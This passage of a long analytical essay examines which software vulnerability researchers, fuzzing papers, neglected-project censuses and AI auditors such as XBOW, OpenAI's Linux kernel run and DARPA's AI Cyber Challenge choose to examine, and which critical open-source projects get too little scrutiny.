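| Target | Zero-days, 2025 | Newest 20 catalogue entries | Papers on the closest topics, 1980–2023 |
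|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, appliances and management tools for organisations | 48% | 12 | Web application flaws 134, firewall and network configuration 122 |
| Phone and desktop operating systems | 44% | 1 | Android apps 448, kernel security 161 |
| Browsers | under 10% | 2 | Web and browser security 226 |
| Office and file-archive programs | no separate figure | 2 | No topic of their own |
| Cameras and video recorders | no separate figure | 3 | Connected devices 153, firmware testing 94 |
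| Processors, through side channels | no separate figure | 0 | 469 |

The columns measure different things, so only large gaps between them are meaningful. Twenty entries is a small sample, and the papers go back to 1980. Many propose defences or study privacy and don't look for flaws. Flaws in blockchain programs rarely get a CVE record, so those used in thefts hardly ever appear in the catalogue.

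Even so, none of the 100 topics is about business servers and appliances (the first row), although attackers use more flaws in these than in anything else. One likely reason is that these products are harder to get and study. Anyone can download Android or an open-source library, but a corporate firewall is expensive, its code is secret, and its licence may forbid taking it apart.

Pwn2Own has done better here. In May 2025 a contestant in Berlin broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's document server, by combining two flaws. By July attackers were using both, along with a variant that got round Microsoft's first fix. All three are among the 20 entries in the table. A contest with a fixed list of targets can follow risk closely if its organisers choose the targets well.

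Exploited and published flaws also differ in which types rank highest. CWE, a public classification of software weaknesses, ranks types by how often they appear in CVE records and how severe they are. In January 2026 its staff applied the same method to 182 records from CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. OS command injection, where an attacker inserts commands into what a program passes to the operating system, ranked first among exploited flaws but ninth among published ones. Leaving an important function without a login check ranked fourth among exploited flaws and 21st among published ones. Cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's script in another visitor's browser, ranked first among published flaws but tenth among exploited ones. SQL injection, a way of tampering with database queries, ranked second among published flaws but outside the top ten among exploited ones.

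Published flaws are a poor guide to the flaws attackers use. CWE's staff suggest that scanning tools may find some types more easily, and that attackers prefer flaws that let them run their own code. They also warn that defenders may fail to notice some attacks, such as cross-site request forgery, which would make these attacks look rarer than they are.

Academic research matches real attacks much better on memory errors. These mistakes in handling memory, like the picture program that trusted a false size, account for three of the ten most exploited types. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) cites a figure of 72% for the share of zero-days over 12 years that came from them. About 800 papers fall under topics related to memory errors and defences against them (control-flow attacks, kernel memory, buffer overflows and fuzzing). Injection flaws also take three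 of the ten places, including first, but web application flaws and web security together have 360 papers, many of them not about injection. Memory errors are a real danger, but the balance of research looks wrong for the attacks that organisations now face.

### What researchers test their tools on

Researchers who invent a new fuzzer have to choose programs to run it on to show that it works. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviews how researchers evaluate fuzzers, using a random sample of 150 of the 289 fuzzing papers that seven leading conferences published between 2018 and 2023. The sampled papers used about nine programs each on average, and 753 different programs in total. About 76% of those programs appeared in only one paper.

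The most common programs were objdump and readelf, with 25 papers each, followed by nm and tcpdump with 20 each, and the image libraries libpng with 19 and libtiff with 17. By a rough calculation from these figures, the 49 programs that appeared in at least five papers are about 7% of the total but account for a third of all the tests.

Objdump, readelf and nm belong to binutils, a set of tools that programmers use to inspect compiled programs. A flaw in one of them is dangerous only if an attacker can get somebody to open a malicious file with it. They are popular with researchers because they are free and because each reads a single file and exits, so a fuzzer can run them over and over. Testing a business server means setting up accounts, a database and a network first.

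Researchers also want comparable results. The standard advice is to test a new fuzzer against an older one, which is easiest on programs that earlier papers used. The papers in the sample compared their fuzzer with 3.2 others on average. The wish for comparable results can keep a bad test in use. LAVA-M, a set of programs with artificially inserted flaws, appeared in 26 of the 150 papers. Specialists now consider it misleading because its flaws are easy for fuzzers to find and don't resemble real ones, and some recent papers include it only so that readers can compare results.

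Fuzzing papers also try to show that they matter by listing CVE records, and this does take researchers to obscure software. Schloegel and colleagues traced 339 records that 35 of the papers claimed:

| Outcome | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and fixed or at least acknowledged | 145 | 43% |
| Details still withheld | 88 | 26% |
| Ignored by the maintainers | 69 | 20% |
| Invalid | 37 | 11% |

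Of the records that were not withheld, 58% were valid. In 14 cases the project had been abandoned years earlier or had never had more than a handful of users. Many of the ignored reports concerned mjs, a small JavaScript engine that had gone two years without an update while reports from fuzzers piled up, and yasm, whose maintainer had moved on to other work. The finders usually sent no fix. One paper claimed 26 records. Six records for mjs described the same bug.

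Prestige can therefore bring neglected software some attention, but the attention is low-quality. A researcher who needs a long list of CVE records has good reason to pick software with many easy flaws, whether or not anyone uses it. The maintainers get reports they have no time for, and one now calls the results "fuzzer fake CVEs".

### What papers on AI use as tests

Research on finding flaws with machine learning has grown quickly. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) covers 1,522 papers about vulnerability data, not all of them on language models. The number published each year rose from 117 in 2023 to 255 in 2024, 429 in 2025, and 554 in only part of 2026.

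*When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), a survey of methods that learn from few labelled examples, reports that most experiments use the same handful of code collections. The most common is Big-Vul, a set of C and C++ code from open-source projects with CVE records. The next most common are collections from single projects, such as the video tool FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. Web applications, where most injection flaws occur, are usually written in languages other than C and C++.

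Collections like Big-Vul are also biased, because they contain the flaws that people found and recorded. Projects that nobody examined contribute few examples or none. A model trained on these collections gets better at recognising the flaws that earlier searchers noticed, in the kinds of code they searched. The survey also warns that a model may learn patterns specific to particular projects instead of what makes code vulnerable, which would make it less useful on an unfamiliar library.

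In more recent work, researchers give a language model tools and let it search real software. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 53,000 papers, company reports and news items for a second review titled *SoK*. Of these, 6,604 reported results on real software from 2024 or later. They rated each system on how much it did without human help and how many of its findings were correct. Their top grade for correctness goes to systems that match experts on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years.

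Finding a flaw in heavily searched code is a sensible measure of skill, because many capable people missed it. But this means a team that wants to prove its system is the best has reason to point it at the most heavily searched code it can find. The same system would probably find more flaws per hour in a library that nobody had examined, but those flaws would do less for the team's reputation.

### Do famous targets help everyone?

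Studying famous programs may still help people who use other software, because the same methods can work there. A fuzzer that gets better at finding bugs in libpng will often get better at finding them in other programs that read images. The newest entry in the August 2025 catalogue was a memory error in the part of Apple's systems that reads images. OSS-Fuzz also brings fuzzing to many open-source projects that would never appear in a research paper.

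The evidence on how methods spread is mixed. The fuzzers that the 150 papers built on most often, AFL, AFL++, libFuzzer and syzkaller, all came from outside academic research. Only three of the academic tools served as a comparison in more than five later papers. But AFL++ and the LibAFL toolkit have absorbed many academic techniques, so people may use a technique without running the tool that introduced it.

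Results on familiar programs may also be weaker than they look. Schloegel and colleagues tried to reproduce eight papers and could not fully confirm their claims. One fuzzer found the crashes its paper reported in one program only after the testers lowered a memory limit, a step the paper didn't mention. The fuzzer also reported far more "unique crashes" than AFL, but in three programs these came from three bugs, while AFL found four. Of the 150 papers, 63% used no statistical test, although fuzzing is random, so two runs of the same tool can differ a lot.

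The methods are also limited by who uses them. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), a study of people who attack systems professionally, separates researchers, who look for new flaws, from practitioners, who mostly look for configuration mistakes, known flaws and new cases of known attacks. Fuzzers are more useful to the researchers. Practitioners are closer to the attacks that organisations face every day, but they benefit from fuzzers only when the researchers' findings reach them.

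The best defence of novelty is that universities should look for attacks nobody has thought of, because attackers and companies already have reasons to study the known ones. Side channels are absent from the list of most exploited flaws, which might mean that the 469 papers on them were wasted, or that researchers warned processor makers before criminals learned the technique. A catalogue of attacks can't show which attacks research prevented. Walter and colleagues prefer a wider spread of topics, but they concede that specialising also produces discoveries and that nobody has defined the best balance.

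Researchers who look for novelty can leave a subject before its problems are solved. Between 2014 and 2018, the number of papers on detecting flaws in web applications fell by about two a year. Demir and colleagues suggest that topics decline as they mature and pass to engineers. That may be true of encryption standards, but it seems unlikely for web applications, since injection flaws still lead the list of exploited vulnerabilities. Demir and colleagues also say that conferences undervalue studies of whether security research does any good, and note that USENIX Security listed such studies as a topic in its 2025 call for papers but dropped them in 2026.

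None of these rewards cover applying known methods to software that nobody has examined. Someone who ran an existing fuzzer on fifty such libraries, checked every crash and wrote the fixes might prevent more harm than the inventor of a slightly better fuzzer. But the work would contain no new idea to present at a conference, and most of the libraries would have no bounty.

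## Which critical open-source projects get too little scrutiny?

The most likely candidates are old components installed on a great many systems and maintained by one or two people, often unpaid. Libraries that read compressed files, documents or network messages are typical. No published list of these projects is reliable, because the available measures show how popular or busy a project is, and nobody records how many hours people have spent searching it for flaws.

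### Three failures

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in the encryption library OpenSSL for more than two years. An attacker could send a server a short message with a false length and receive back whatever lay next to the message in memory, sometimes including passwords or encryption keys. Champion and Hill (2024), in *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software*, cite estimates that the flaw left 24% to 55% of the most visited websites vulnerable and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to fix.

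OpenSSL had very little money. Its foundation employed one full-time developer and took in $2,000 of donations in the year before, according to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the next Heartbleed bug lurking?* ACM Queue calculates that $2,000 buys about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, for more than half a million lines of code. The foundation also had consulting income, which never passed $1 million a year, but customers paid for particular jobs. Its fundraiser, Steve Marquess, wanted at least six full-time developers who would not have to chase such work. Accounts of the team's size range from four core volunteers to 11 developers, either of which is tiny for software that protected most encrypted web connections.

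Log4j is a library that Java programs use to record events. From 2013 it included a minor feature that looked up references inside the text it was recording. An attacker could type a suitable reference into, say, a login box, and the program would fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. Nobody reported this until late 2021, although volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation were still releasing new versions and researchers had described the general technique at Black Hat in 2016. Ordinary fuzzing would probably have missed the flaw because it doesn't cause a crash.

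Someone deliberately planted the flaw in xz-utils, a set of compression tools maintained by one tired volunteer. The Wilson Center describes how accounts with no earlier history pressed him to accept help from a contributor using the name Jia Tan, who added a backdoor to the new versions in February 2024. Some Linux systems load the xz library into the program that handles remote logins, so the attacker could have got into those machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, caught the backdoor in March because logins had become about half a second slower. He reported that mostly pre-release systems had picked up the bad versions, according to a reply quoting him on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024).

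More auditing would probably have caught Heartbleed and the Log4j flaw. It might well have missed the xz backdoor, because part of the attack was in the release files, not the public code. The xz project needed a second maintainer whom people had reason to trust.

### The 2015 census

After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation looked for other projects at risk of a similar failure. It scored 428 packages for risk, nearly all from Debian, a version of Linux. Packages earned points for past CVE records, popularity, handling untrusted data, having no website, and being written in C, which makes memory errors easy to introduce. Having had no contributors in the past year counted most, at up to 5 of 13 points.

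*Revisiting the 2015 open source census* (Nesbitt, 2026) compares the census list with what happened over the next ten years. Xz-utils ranked 254th, with 6 points, although a reviewer had typed "Vital, a vulnerability here could be very serious" beside it. It had five contributors on paper, which removed the largest item from its score, but in practice one person did the work. Jia Tan's arrival would have made the project look even healthier.

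The list is more convincing near the top. Libexpat, which reads XML documents, ranked first, and its maintenance had more or less stopped. It later received funding and now has active maintainers. The file-copying tool rsync ranked 12th, and in early 2025 it received six CVE records, one with a severity of 9.8. Nesbitt thinks a security engineer on each of the top 50 projects would have caught real flaws. That seems right, but he picks his examples with hindsight and doesn't count how many of the 50 turned out to be fine.

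Another XML library, libxml2, was correctly ranked 148th because it was popular and had few contributors, but it never got the help it needed. In 2025 its only maintainer stepped down. He had already stopped handling private security reports because checking them had become an unpaid part-time job.

Some of the worst flaws of the decade were in software that the census left out. Its 428 projects did not include sudo and polkit, which control when ordinary users may act as administrators. Each had a flaw that let any local user take over the machine, for about ten years in sudo and twelve in polkit. The census also left out Log4j, which would have looked safe under its scoring because it is written in Java and the census added risk points for code in C.

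### What companies build into their products

The Linux Foundation's second census, conducted with researchers at Harvard, started from scans of the code that thousands of companies use. These scans reflect real reliance better than Debian's figures because they include libraries inside private products. CPO Magazine reports that 136 developers wrote about 80% of the lines of code in the top 50 packages. If none of them worked on more than one package, that would be an average of fewer than three developers per package.

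Lines of code are a crude measure, because someone can write most of a library and leave, while the person who now answers its security reports adds hardly any lines. Still, few people know these packages well enough to judge a report of a subtle flaw or write a safe fix.

### Ranking packages by importance and by speed of repair

*Underproduction* (Champion and Hill, 2021) is the most careful attempt to measure neglect. Champion and Hill call a package underproduced when its quality is low relative to its importance, and they expect this wherever volunteers choose their own tasks.

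1. They take all 21,902 source packages in Debian, with the full history of 461,656 bug reports.
2. They estimate each package's quality from how fast people resolve its bugs. The model allows for the severity of each bug and includes bugs that are still open. Where a package has only a few reports, its estimate stays close to the Debian average.
3. They measure importance by the number of installations among 201,484 computers whose owners share this information with Debian, on one day in July 2020.
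4. They rank the packages on both scales, from 1 for the slowest repairs or the fewest installations up to 21,902, and compare the ranks.

The comparison is a logarithm:

U = ln(importance rank ÷ quality rank)

U is 0 for a package with the same rank on both scales, and ln 10, or about 2.3, for one that ranks 20,000th for installations and 2,000th for quality. Champion and Hill repeat the calculation with 4,000 plausible values of each package's quality and count a package as underproduced only if the whole 95% interval for U lies above zero.

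At least 4,327 packages, about one in five, pass that test. The true number could be much higher, because 14,604 packages had ten or fewer bug reports, usually too few to tell whether a package passes.

Of the 30 most underproduced packages, 19 are desktop software. Twelve belong to the main Linux desktop systems, and the other seven include the Bluetooth software and two tools for writing CDs and DVDs. A program that manages power settings was the most underproduced. Much of this software may matter little to businesses, but Champion and Hill point out that these packages have enormous numbers of users and that many other packages rely on them. They also found serious bugs in these packages alongside cosmetic ones.

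The list still looks quite unlike the failures above, partly because slow repair isn't the same as insecurity. A disc-writing tool may have display bugs that nobody fixes for years without endangering anyone. Nobody had reported the flaw in Log4j, so no measure of repair speed could have detected it. Champion and Hill also treat a bug as closed once Debian's volunteers forward it to the software's original developers, who would usually have to fix a vulnerability. A package can therefore rank well even if those developers never fix anything.

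The score is also logarithmic, so the most installed package in Debian would score only about 0.7 if its repair speed were middling. High scores go to packages whose repairs are among the slowest, so a vital library with mediocre maintenance ranks far down the list.

To check the measure, Champion and Hill looked at how often someone other than the responsible maintainer updated a package, which Debian treats as a warning sign. Their model predicts about 0.05 such updates for a package with U = 0 and 0.5 for one with U = 5, so high scores do go to packages that Debian's volunteers see as being in trouble. They acknowledge that the check isn't fully independent, because a package with many users and slow repairs would attract outside help anyway. Nobody has yet shown that a high U predicts vulnerabilities.

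In a 2024 follow-up, Champion and Hill looked for causes of underproduction in 6,551 of the packages. Older packages are more often underproduced, with each extra year in Debian associated with about 15% higher odds in their simplest model. To their surprise, each extra person who uploads new versions is also associated with higher odds, by about 20% in the full model. Struggling packages may attract more helpers, or people may each take less care when many share the work. Data from a single point in time can't show which explanation is right. They also found that the people working on bugs in underproduced packages tend to be well-connected contributors, who may be taking on too much work. So the 2015 census, which gave the most weight to contributor count, may have been wrong to treat more contributors as a sign of lower risk.

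### The criticality score

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, publishes a score from 0 to 1 for how much the world depends on a project. OpenSSF's *Criticality score* combines ten numbers from GitHub, the site where most open-source developers keep their code, using a formula by the programmer Rob Pike:

score = Σ α·[log(1 + S) ÷ log(1 + max(S, T))] ÷ Σ α

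S is the value of an input, α is its weight, and T is the threshold above which a larger value no longer raises the score. The logarithms keep a few very large values from dominating the rest. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, scores 0.99.

The weights are OpenSSF's defaults. The two libraries in this table are invented, and other developers rely on them equally.

| Input | Weight | Quiet library | Busy library |
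|---|---|---|---|
| Age in months | 1 | 240 | 240 |
| Months since last update | −1 | 24 | 0 |
| Contributors | 2 | 3 | 500 |
| Organisations they belong to | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Commits (code changes) per week | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Releases in the past year | 0.5 | 0 | 12 |
| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 0 | 200 |
| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 0 | 300 |
| Comments per issue | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Mentions in commit messages | 2 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
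| **Score** | | **0.32** | **0.85** |

Only the last input is a direct sign of reliance, and it can contribute at most 0.24 to the score. Nearly all the others raise the score when a project is more active. If the quiet library's maintainers disappeared for ten years, its score would fall to 0.28 even if just as many developers still used it. OpenSSF reasons that people are less likely to rely on a project that nobody updates. That is probably true of most projects on GitHub, but not of the neglected critical ones. Anyone looking for those should measure reach and upkeep separately, but the score adds them together.

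*Apples and apples?* (Plate, 2022) compared the score with the second census. Plate could score 1,342 of the 1,833 packages that companies used. These averaged 0.45, some scored as low as 0.02, and few of their projects appeared among the score's top 200 for each programming language. He notes that the score counts only open-source dependents and that the census may lean towards older software. Given how the score is weighted, widely used libraries with little project activity probably also explain some of the gap.

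People also disagree about what "critical" should mean. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (2024) notes that counts of dependents and users may not match well with what Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for open-source upkeep, considers foundational technology.

### Popular, relied on, and searched

Download counts also mislead, because many of the channels that distribute software don't report them. Curl, a program for transferring data, comes with every Linux distribution and is built into a vast number of products, but in March 2026 its lead developer noticed a dashboard that gave it 10,467 downloads for the year. The number came from a service run by Nesbitt, which had accurately counted downloads from the few channels that publish them. The problem is worst for C libraries, because Linux distributions mostly don't report downloads, while the package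 collections for JavaScript and Python do.

Vulnerability counts are even harder to interpret. The 2015 census gave a project up to 3 points of risk for past CVE records, so a library that nobody had examined looked safer than one that experts had reviewed and fixed. OpenSSL had fewer reported bugs before Heartbleed than after it, according to work by Walden that Champion and Hill cite. The count rose because far more people were examining the code, not because the code had become worse.

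The CVE catalogue does not record searches that find nothing, so a widely used library with no CVEs, no fuzzing and no published audit is better described as unexamined than as safe.

### Maintainers, money and abandoned packages

About half of the 13,000 most downloaded packages on npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, had only one maintainer in August 2025, according to Open Source Security (2025). These packages each had more than a million downloads that month. Of the ten with more than a billion, nine had several maintainers. Many people own more than one package, so fewer people are behind this software than the number of packages suggests. Some of the packages are tiny, though, and need little work.

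Estimates of how many projects are abandoned vary widely because studies define abandonment differently. Another OpenSSF tool, Scorecard, rates a project's security practices from 0 to 10. Its "Maintained" check gives full marks for at least one commit a week over the past 90 days. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 75.9% of packages on PyPI, the main Python collection, scored 0 on this check.

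That number greatly overstates the danger. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Weekend at Bernie's* that many of the most relied-on packages are about forty lines long and finished, so they don't need commits. He asks instead whether anyone would answer if you got in touch. This is the right test for security, because a finished package becomes dangerous when someone finds a flaw and nobody releases a fix. It is also harder to apply, since maintainers who have moved on seldom mark their projects as closed.

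Sonatype, a company that sells tools for managing open-source components, estimates that up to 15% of the components large organisations use are abandoned or past the end of their supported life. IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development* (2026) reports the figure. Unlike the PyPI figure, it covers software that companies depend on, but it is an upper limit.

There is less evidence on pay. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in 2024 the Linux Foundation took in $292 million and the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, took in $2.4 million. These figures show that money for open source is concentrated in a few organisations. They don't show what a maintainer earns, because they are the incomes of whole organisations with different jobs, and some maintainers have employers who pay them to do this work.

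Even OpenSSL, the most famous case of neglect, has struggled to get steady funding from the attention it received. After Heartbleed, a Linux Foundation programme paid for a security audit and for two full-time people for three years. OpenSSL (2023) calls this a short-term measure, and says sponsorship has since varied from year to year and contract work has not brought in reliable income.

### Software for farms

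Most of these measures cover general-purpose packages, and much less is known about industry-specific software. *AgOSS* (Dudhaiya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) collects 66 open-source projects that farming relies on, including drone autopilots, field sensors and record-keeping systems. Fifty-five are specific to agriculture, and 11 are general tools that they build on, such as small operating systems for devices.

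The agricultural projects scored much lower on Scorecard, with a median rating of 3.3 against 5.2 for the general tools. But the agricultural projects averaged 17 contributors, and the general tools 983. When the team compared 47 of the agricultural projects with non-agricultural ones of similar size, age and activity, the median gap shrank to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. After a further adjustment for popularity, the gap disappeared.

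Dudhaiya and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from small teams rather than from farming. They acknowledge that, with so few projects, they could have missed a modest difference between farm software and other software. Their advice to pay for more contributors instead of creating special rules for farm software seems sound either way, although Champion and Hill's results suggest that more contributors do not necessarily mean better upkeep.

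Scorecard was a poor guide to danger here as well. Scores rose with the number of contributors but had no detectable link with the number of known vulnerabilities in a project's dependencies. Of the 55 projects whose dependencies the team could list, 36 used at least one package with a known vulnerability, and ten used one with a flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. One farm-work app with three contributors had 1,741 dependencies containing 235 known vulnerabilities.

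Those flaws were already known, so they are evidence of slow updating. Nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws remain in the farm projects' own code, and few people seem to be looking. Only three of the 66 projects earned any credit on Scorecard's fuzzing check, which looks for the use of services such as OSS-Fuzz. The sensor software used in the fields is the hardest to assess, because GitHub could not produce a list of dependencies for five of the 14 sensor projects.

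## How do AI auditors choose what to examine?

People make most of the choices about what an AI auditor examines. They decide which projects it will see and write most of the rules it uses to choose which code to read closely. They have directed AI auditors to websites with bounty programmes, the Linux kernel and, in one unusual case, thousands of widely installed libraries that few people had searched for vulnerabilities.

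### The stages of an audit

An AI audit of source code usually goes like this:

1. Someone chooses the projects.
2. The system narrows each project down to the files or functions that look most promising, because reading everything closely costs too much.
3. It investigates those, for example by tracing whether data from outside can reach a risky memory operation.
4. It tries to reproduce the flaw, normally by running the code on an input that makes it crash.
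5. A person checks what is left and reports it to the maintainers, sometimes with a draft fix.

An AI auditor can investigate and reproduce a flaw only if someone has chosen the project and the narrowing step has kept the function that contains it. De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, measured how much the narrowing step loses. They took 75 publicly known memory flaws, restored each project to its state just before the fix, and ran their own AI auditor on it.

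| Point in the search | Flaws still in the running |
|---|---|
| The system has split the project's code into functions | 72 of 75 |
| Pattern-matching tools have flagged suspicious functions | 29 |
| A cap has limited the number of functions per project | 18 |
| An AI model has ranked the rest, and a reviewer reads the top 25 | 16 |

The system missed 59 of the 75 flaws, and it had lost 57 of those 59 before the AI model scored anything, so a better model would have helped very little.

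People also wrote the rules that narrowed the search in the AI Cyber Challenge, the best-known contest for such systems, run by the US military's research agency, DARPA. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the seven finalists combined language models with older code-scanning tools and ready-made lists of dangerous operations. The finalist Theori had a model label each candidate vulnerability likely or unlikely, and sent only the top fifth to its expensive investigating agent.

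Claims that a system is fully autonomous often leave out the choice of project. Lbath and colleagues rate systems on a six-level scale, from no contribution to full independence. A system at the second-highest level finishes the job without human help on a target it was given. Only systems at the top level also choose their own targets.

### Websites that improve a ranking

XBOW, a start-up, sells an AI auditor that attacks running websites much as an outside hacker would. In 2025 it entered the system in HackerOne's programmes, and by June the system was first on the platform's US leaderboard. According to *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025), the company wanted to test the system further because the 104 scenarios of its own and the open-source web applications it had already tried were smaller and simpler than the sites that large companies run.

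HackerOne listed hundreds of thousands of possible targets, far more than the start-up XBOW could afford to test. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* explains that staff built a scoring system to find the ones that would "maximize our return on investment". The system scored sites on features such as login forms, the number of reachable pages, the technology behind the site and whether a firewall protected it. Near-identical copies of a site counted once. None of the features XBOW lists measures how many people use a site or how much a break-in would harm them.

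XBOW's system submitted about 1,060 reports. When XBOW published its account, companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and had accepted another 303 but not fixed them. Another 208 reports, about a fifth, were duplicates. Most of the 303 went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which take reports but usually pay nothing, so the prospect of a ranking drew XBOW to some targets that money would not have. Bugcrowd's points have a similar effect on human researchers.

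XBOW's system searched for vulnerabilities on its own, but people chose its targets. CyberScoop contrasted this manual work with XBOW's statement that the system needs "no human input". Staff sorted through each programme's rules with help from language models, but one programme still expelled XBOW because it banned automatic scanners. Staff also reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires.

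In August 2025, after reaching first place in the worldwide ranking, XBOW stopped pursuing it and turned to testing paying customers' software before release. Its customers now largely decide what it examines.

### One famous program

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, reports 948 flaws from a run on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and every Android phone. The flaws would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine.

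OpenAI's run followed the usual stages. In *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, Leong (2026) describes "scout" agents that chose parts of the code to audit and "analyst" agents that looked for suspicious logic there. Other agents then reproduced 1,724 flaws in isolated virtual machines, tried to build working attacks and drafted fixes. Human researchers checked the findings before reporting them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which quotes Axios.

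The scouts narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, 7% of the code, according to the Russian news site OpenNET (2026) in *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux*. Much of the kernel consists of drivers for particular devices, so a lot of the other 93% may matter little on a typical server, but some of it may matter on equipment that nobody thought of. Even in this very expensive audit, most of the code got only a quick look.

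The Linux kernel is an excellent choice because its flaws can affect so many systems, but many others were already examining it. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* describes AI bug hunters searching the kernel and maintainers who feel "completely overwhelmed". The Stack's *Linux bug "Copy Fail"* reports that Theori's system took "about an hour" to find a kernel flaw that led to a reliable attack on many versions of Linux. Another finalist in DARPA's contest found kernel flaws that could cripple devices used in critical infrastructure.

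Other laboratories have made similar choices. OpenAI's model also found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic points to a 27-year-old flaw that its model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. As with academic teams, prestige probably influences which software the laboratories examine, even when that software is also important.

The kernel results weaken the argument that famous programs are poor targets because experts must already have found everything worth finding. It is still unclear whether searching ever uses up a program's flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear decline in the rate of discovery in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. If 948 serious flaws were still in the kernel, a well-funded search of a famous program can keep finding serious flaws for a long time.

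### Programs that suit a contest

The organisers of DARPA's challenge aimed to pick software that critical infrastructure and hospitals depend on. The final ran for about 143 hours in August 2025, and they gave each of the seven finalists $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Each team's budget was about $2,500 per challenge if spread evenly over 53 challenges.

The organisers also chose projects partly for convenience. Adapting the systems to each new project had taken a great deal of engineering in the semi-final, so they used OSS-Fuzz as a common format for the final. All 24 projects behind the scored challenges were in OSS-Fuzz, though the organisers had added some of them for the purpose. Five more challenges had no fuzzing target and were not scored. Two of those involved FreeRTOS, an operating system for very small devices, and lwIP, which handles network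 traffic on such devices. Embedded software like this gets little scrutiny partly because it is hard to test automatically.

The list did include xz, libxml2 and Log4j, so the contest reached some neglected critical projects, but xz and Log4j were already famous for their security failures.

Most of the 63 flaws that earned points were artificial. The organisers wrote them by hand, modelling them on old flaws, because a language model might have memorised published ones during training. They planted 12 in Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, and none in dcm4che or Dicoogle, two programs for medical images. The final therefore tested the systems much more than it improved the programs' security.

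In the follow-up, Cybersecurity Dive reports, DARPA set aside $1.4 million for finalists who found and fixed real flaws in important software. Teams proposed the projects and DARPA reviewed the proposals. Each team could earn up to $200,000, but no more than $10,000 per project, so earning the full amount meant working on at least 20 projects. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000.

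The cap pushes people to spread out, but they still examined well-known projects, including Android, Linux and the database programs SQLite and Redis.

DARPA also tried to connect the teams with companies that run or supply critical infrastructure, with much less success. By the time of the report, Theori had agreements with "fewer than five" companies. Some companies thought their own security staff were enough, and others wanted the help but couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits, another finalist, did better with medical devices through a partnership with the US health department, but had to build a new system to read the devices' compiled code. Open-source projects are easy to choose partly because auditors can read the code without asking permission.

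### What one person can do

An individual can now run a small audit for a few dollars. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes finding an unknown flaw in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, using ordinary paid access to OpenAI's o3 model and no extra tools. He chose ksmbd because he was already auditing it by hand, as a break from working on AI, and he first used o3 to test whether it would spot flaws he had found himself.

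Caleb Gross, another security researcher, built a tool that reproduced one of the ksmbd discoveries for about $3 a run. He argues that the hard part is now deciding what to examine, and he gives that job to a language model too. His ranking tool works in small steps:

1. Shuffle the list and split it into groups of about ten.
2. Ask the model to put each group in order.
3. Reshuffle and repeat until the same items keep rising to the top.
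4. Discard the rest and rank the survivors again.

This avoids asking the model to score each item, which tends to give many items nearly the same high score. It is also cheap, costing him about ten cents to rank roughly 600 internet domain endings by how mathematical they sounded.

Gross gave the tool about 2,700 of the most-starred projects on GitHub in three programming languages and asked which were widely used, did security-sensitive work and read untrusted data. The first and last of these criteria are close to reach and exposure. The Linux kernel ranked first, with Redis, the Chromium browser and a self-driving system near the top. He then ranked about 3,000 parts of the kernel, and ksmbd was near the top.

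Gross checks whether a ranking resembles what he would have picked, and rewrites the question if it doesn't. This saves an expert's time but copies the expert's habits, and the model may have learned some of the same habits from public writing about past vulnerabilities. Gross notes that researchers had spent much of the previous year on ksmbd. Projects with few stars could not appear in the results because the starting list left them out.

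### Three rules for finding overlooked libraries

De Wachter and colleagues, who work at Cyrex and Deus Rex, wanted to find memory errors in widely used C and C++ software without using a frontier model. They tried three rules for choosing projects and report the results of each.

The AI auditors started with kinds of program that often contain memory errors, such as those that read documents, media files and network messages. After the early rounds, they found few flaws this way, and most were minor. This may be because fuzzing researchers have favoured the same kinds of program for years.

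Choosing projects by GitHub stars worked worse, filling the list with dead and hobby projects. People rarely remove old stars, so the count measures lifetime popularity and is a poor guide to where the software runs today.

The rule that worked scored each project's reach by how many Linux distributions and other collections carry it, how many Debian packages depend on it and how many Debian users have it installed. It excluded inactive projects and produced a list of 4,245, of which only 311 (7.3%) were in OSS-Fuzz. The others may have been fuzzed by someone else, but the gap is large for software that so many systems install.

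The projects at the top of the reach ranking were heavily fuzzed and hard to break, so the team built a new list for its last rounds. It started with 155,827 packaged projects and kept 2,832 that were actively maintained, written in C or C++, not too large and absent from its earlier searches. Of these, 1,178 handled input that an attacker might control, and the team searched 1,000. Six of the 1,278 new projects it could check on GitHub were in OSS-Fuzz.

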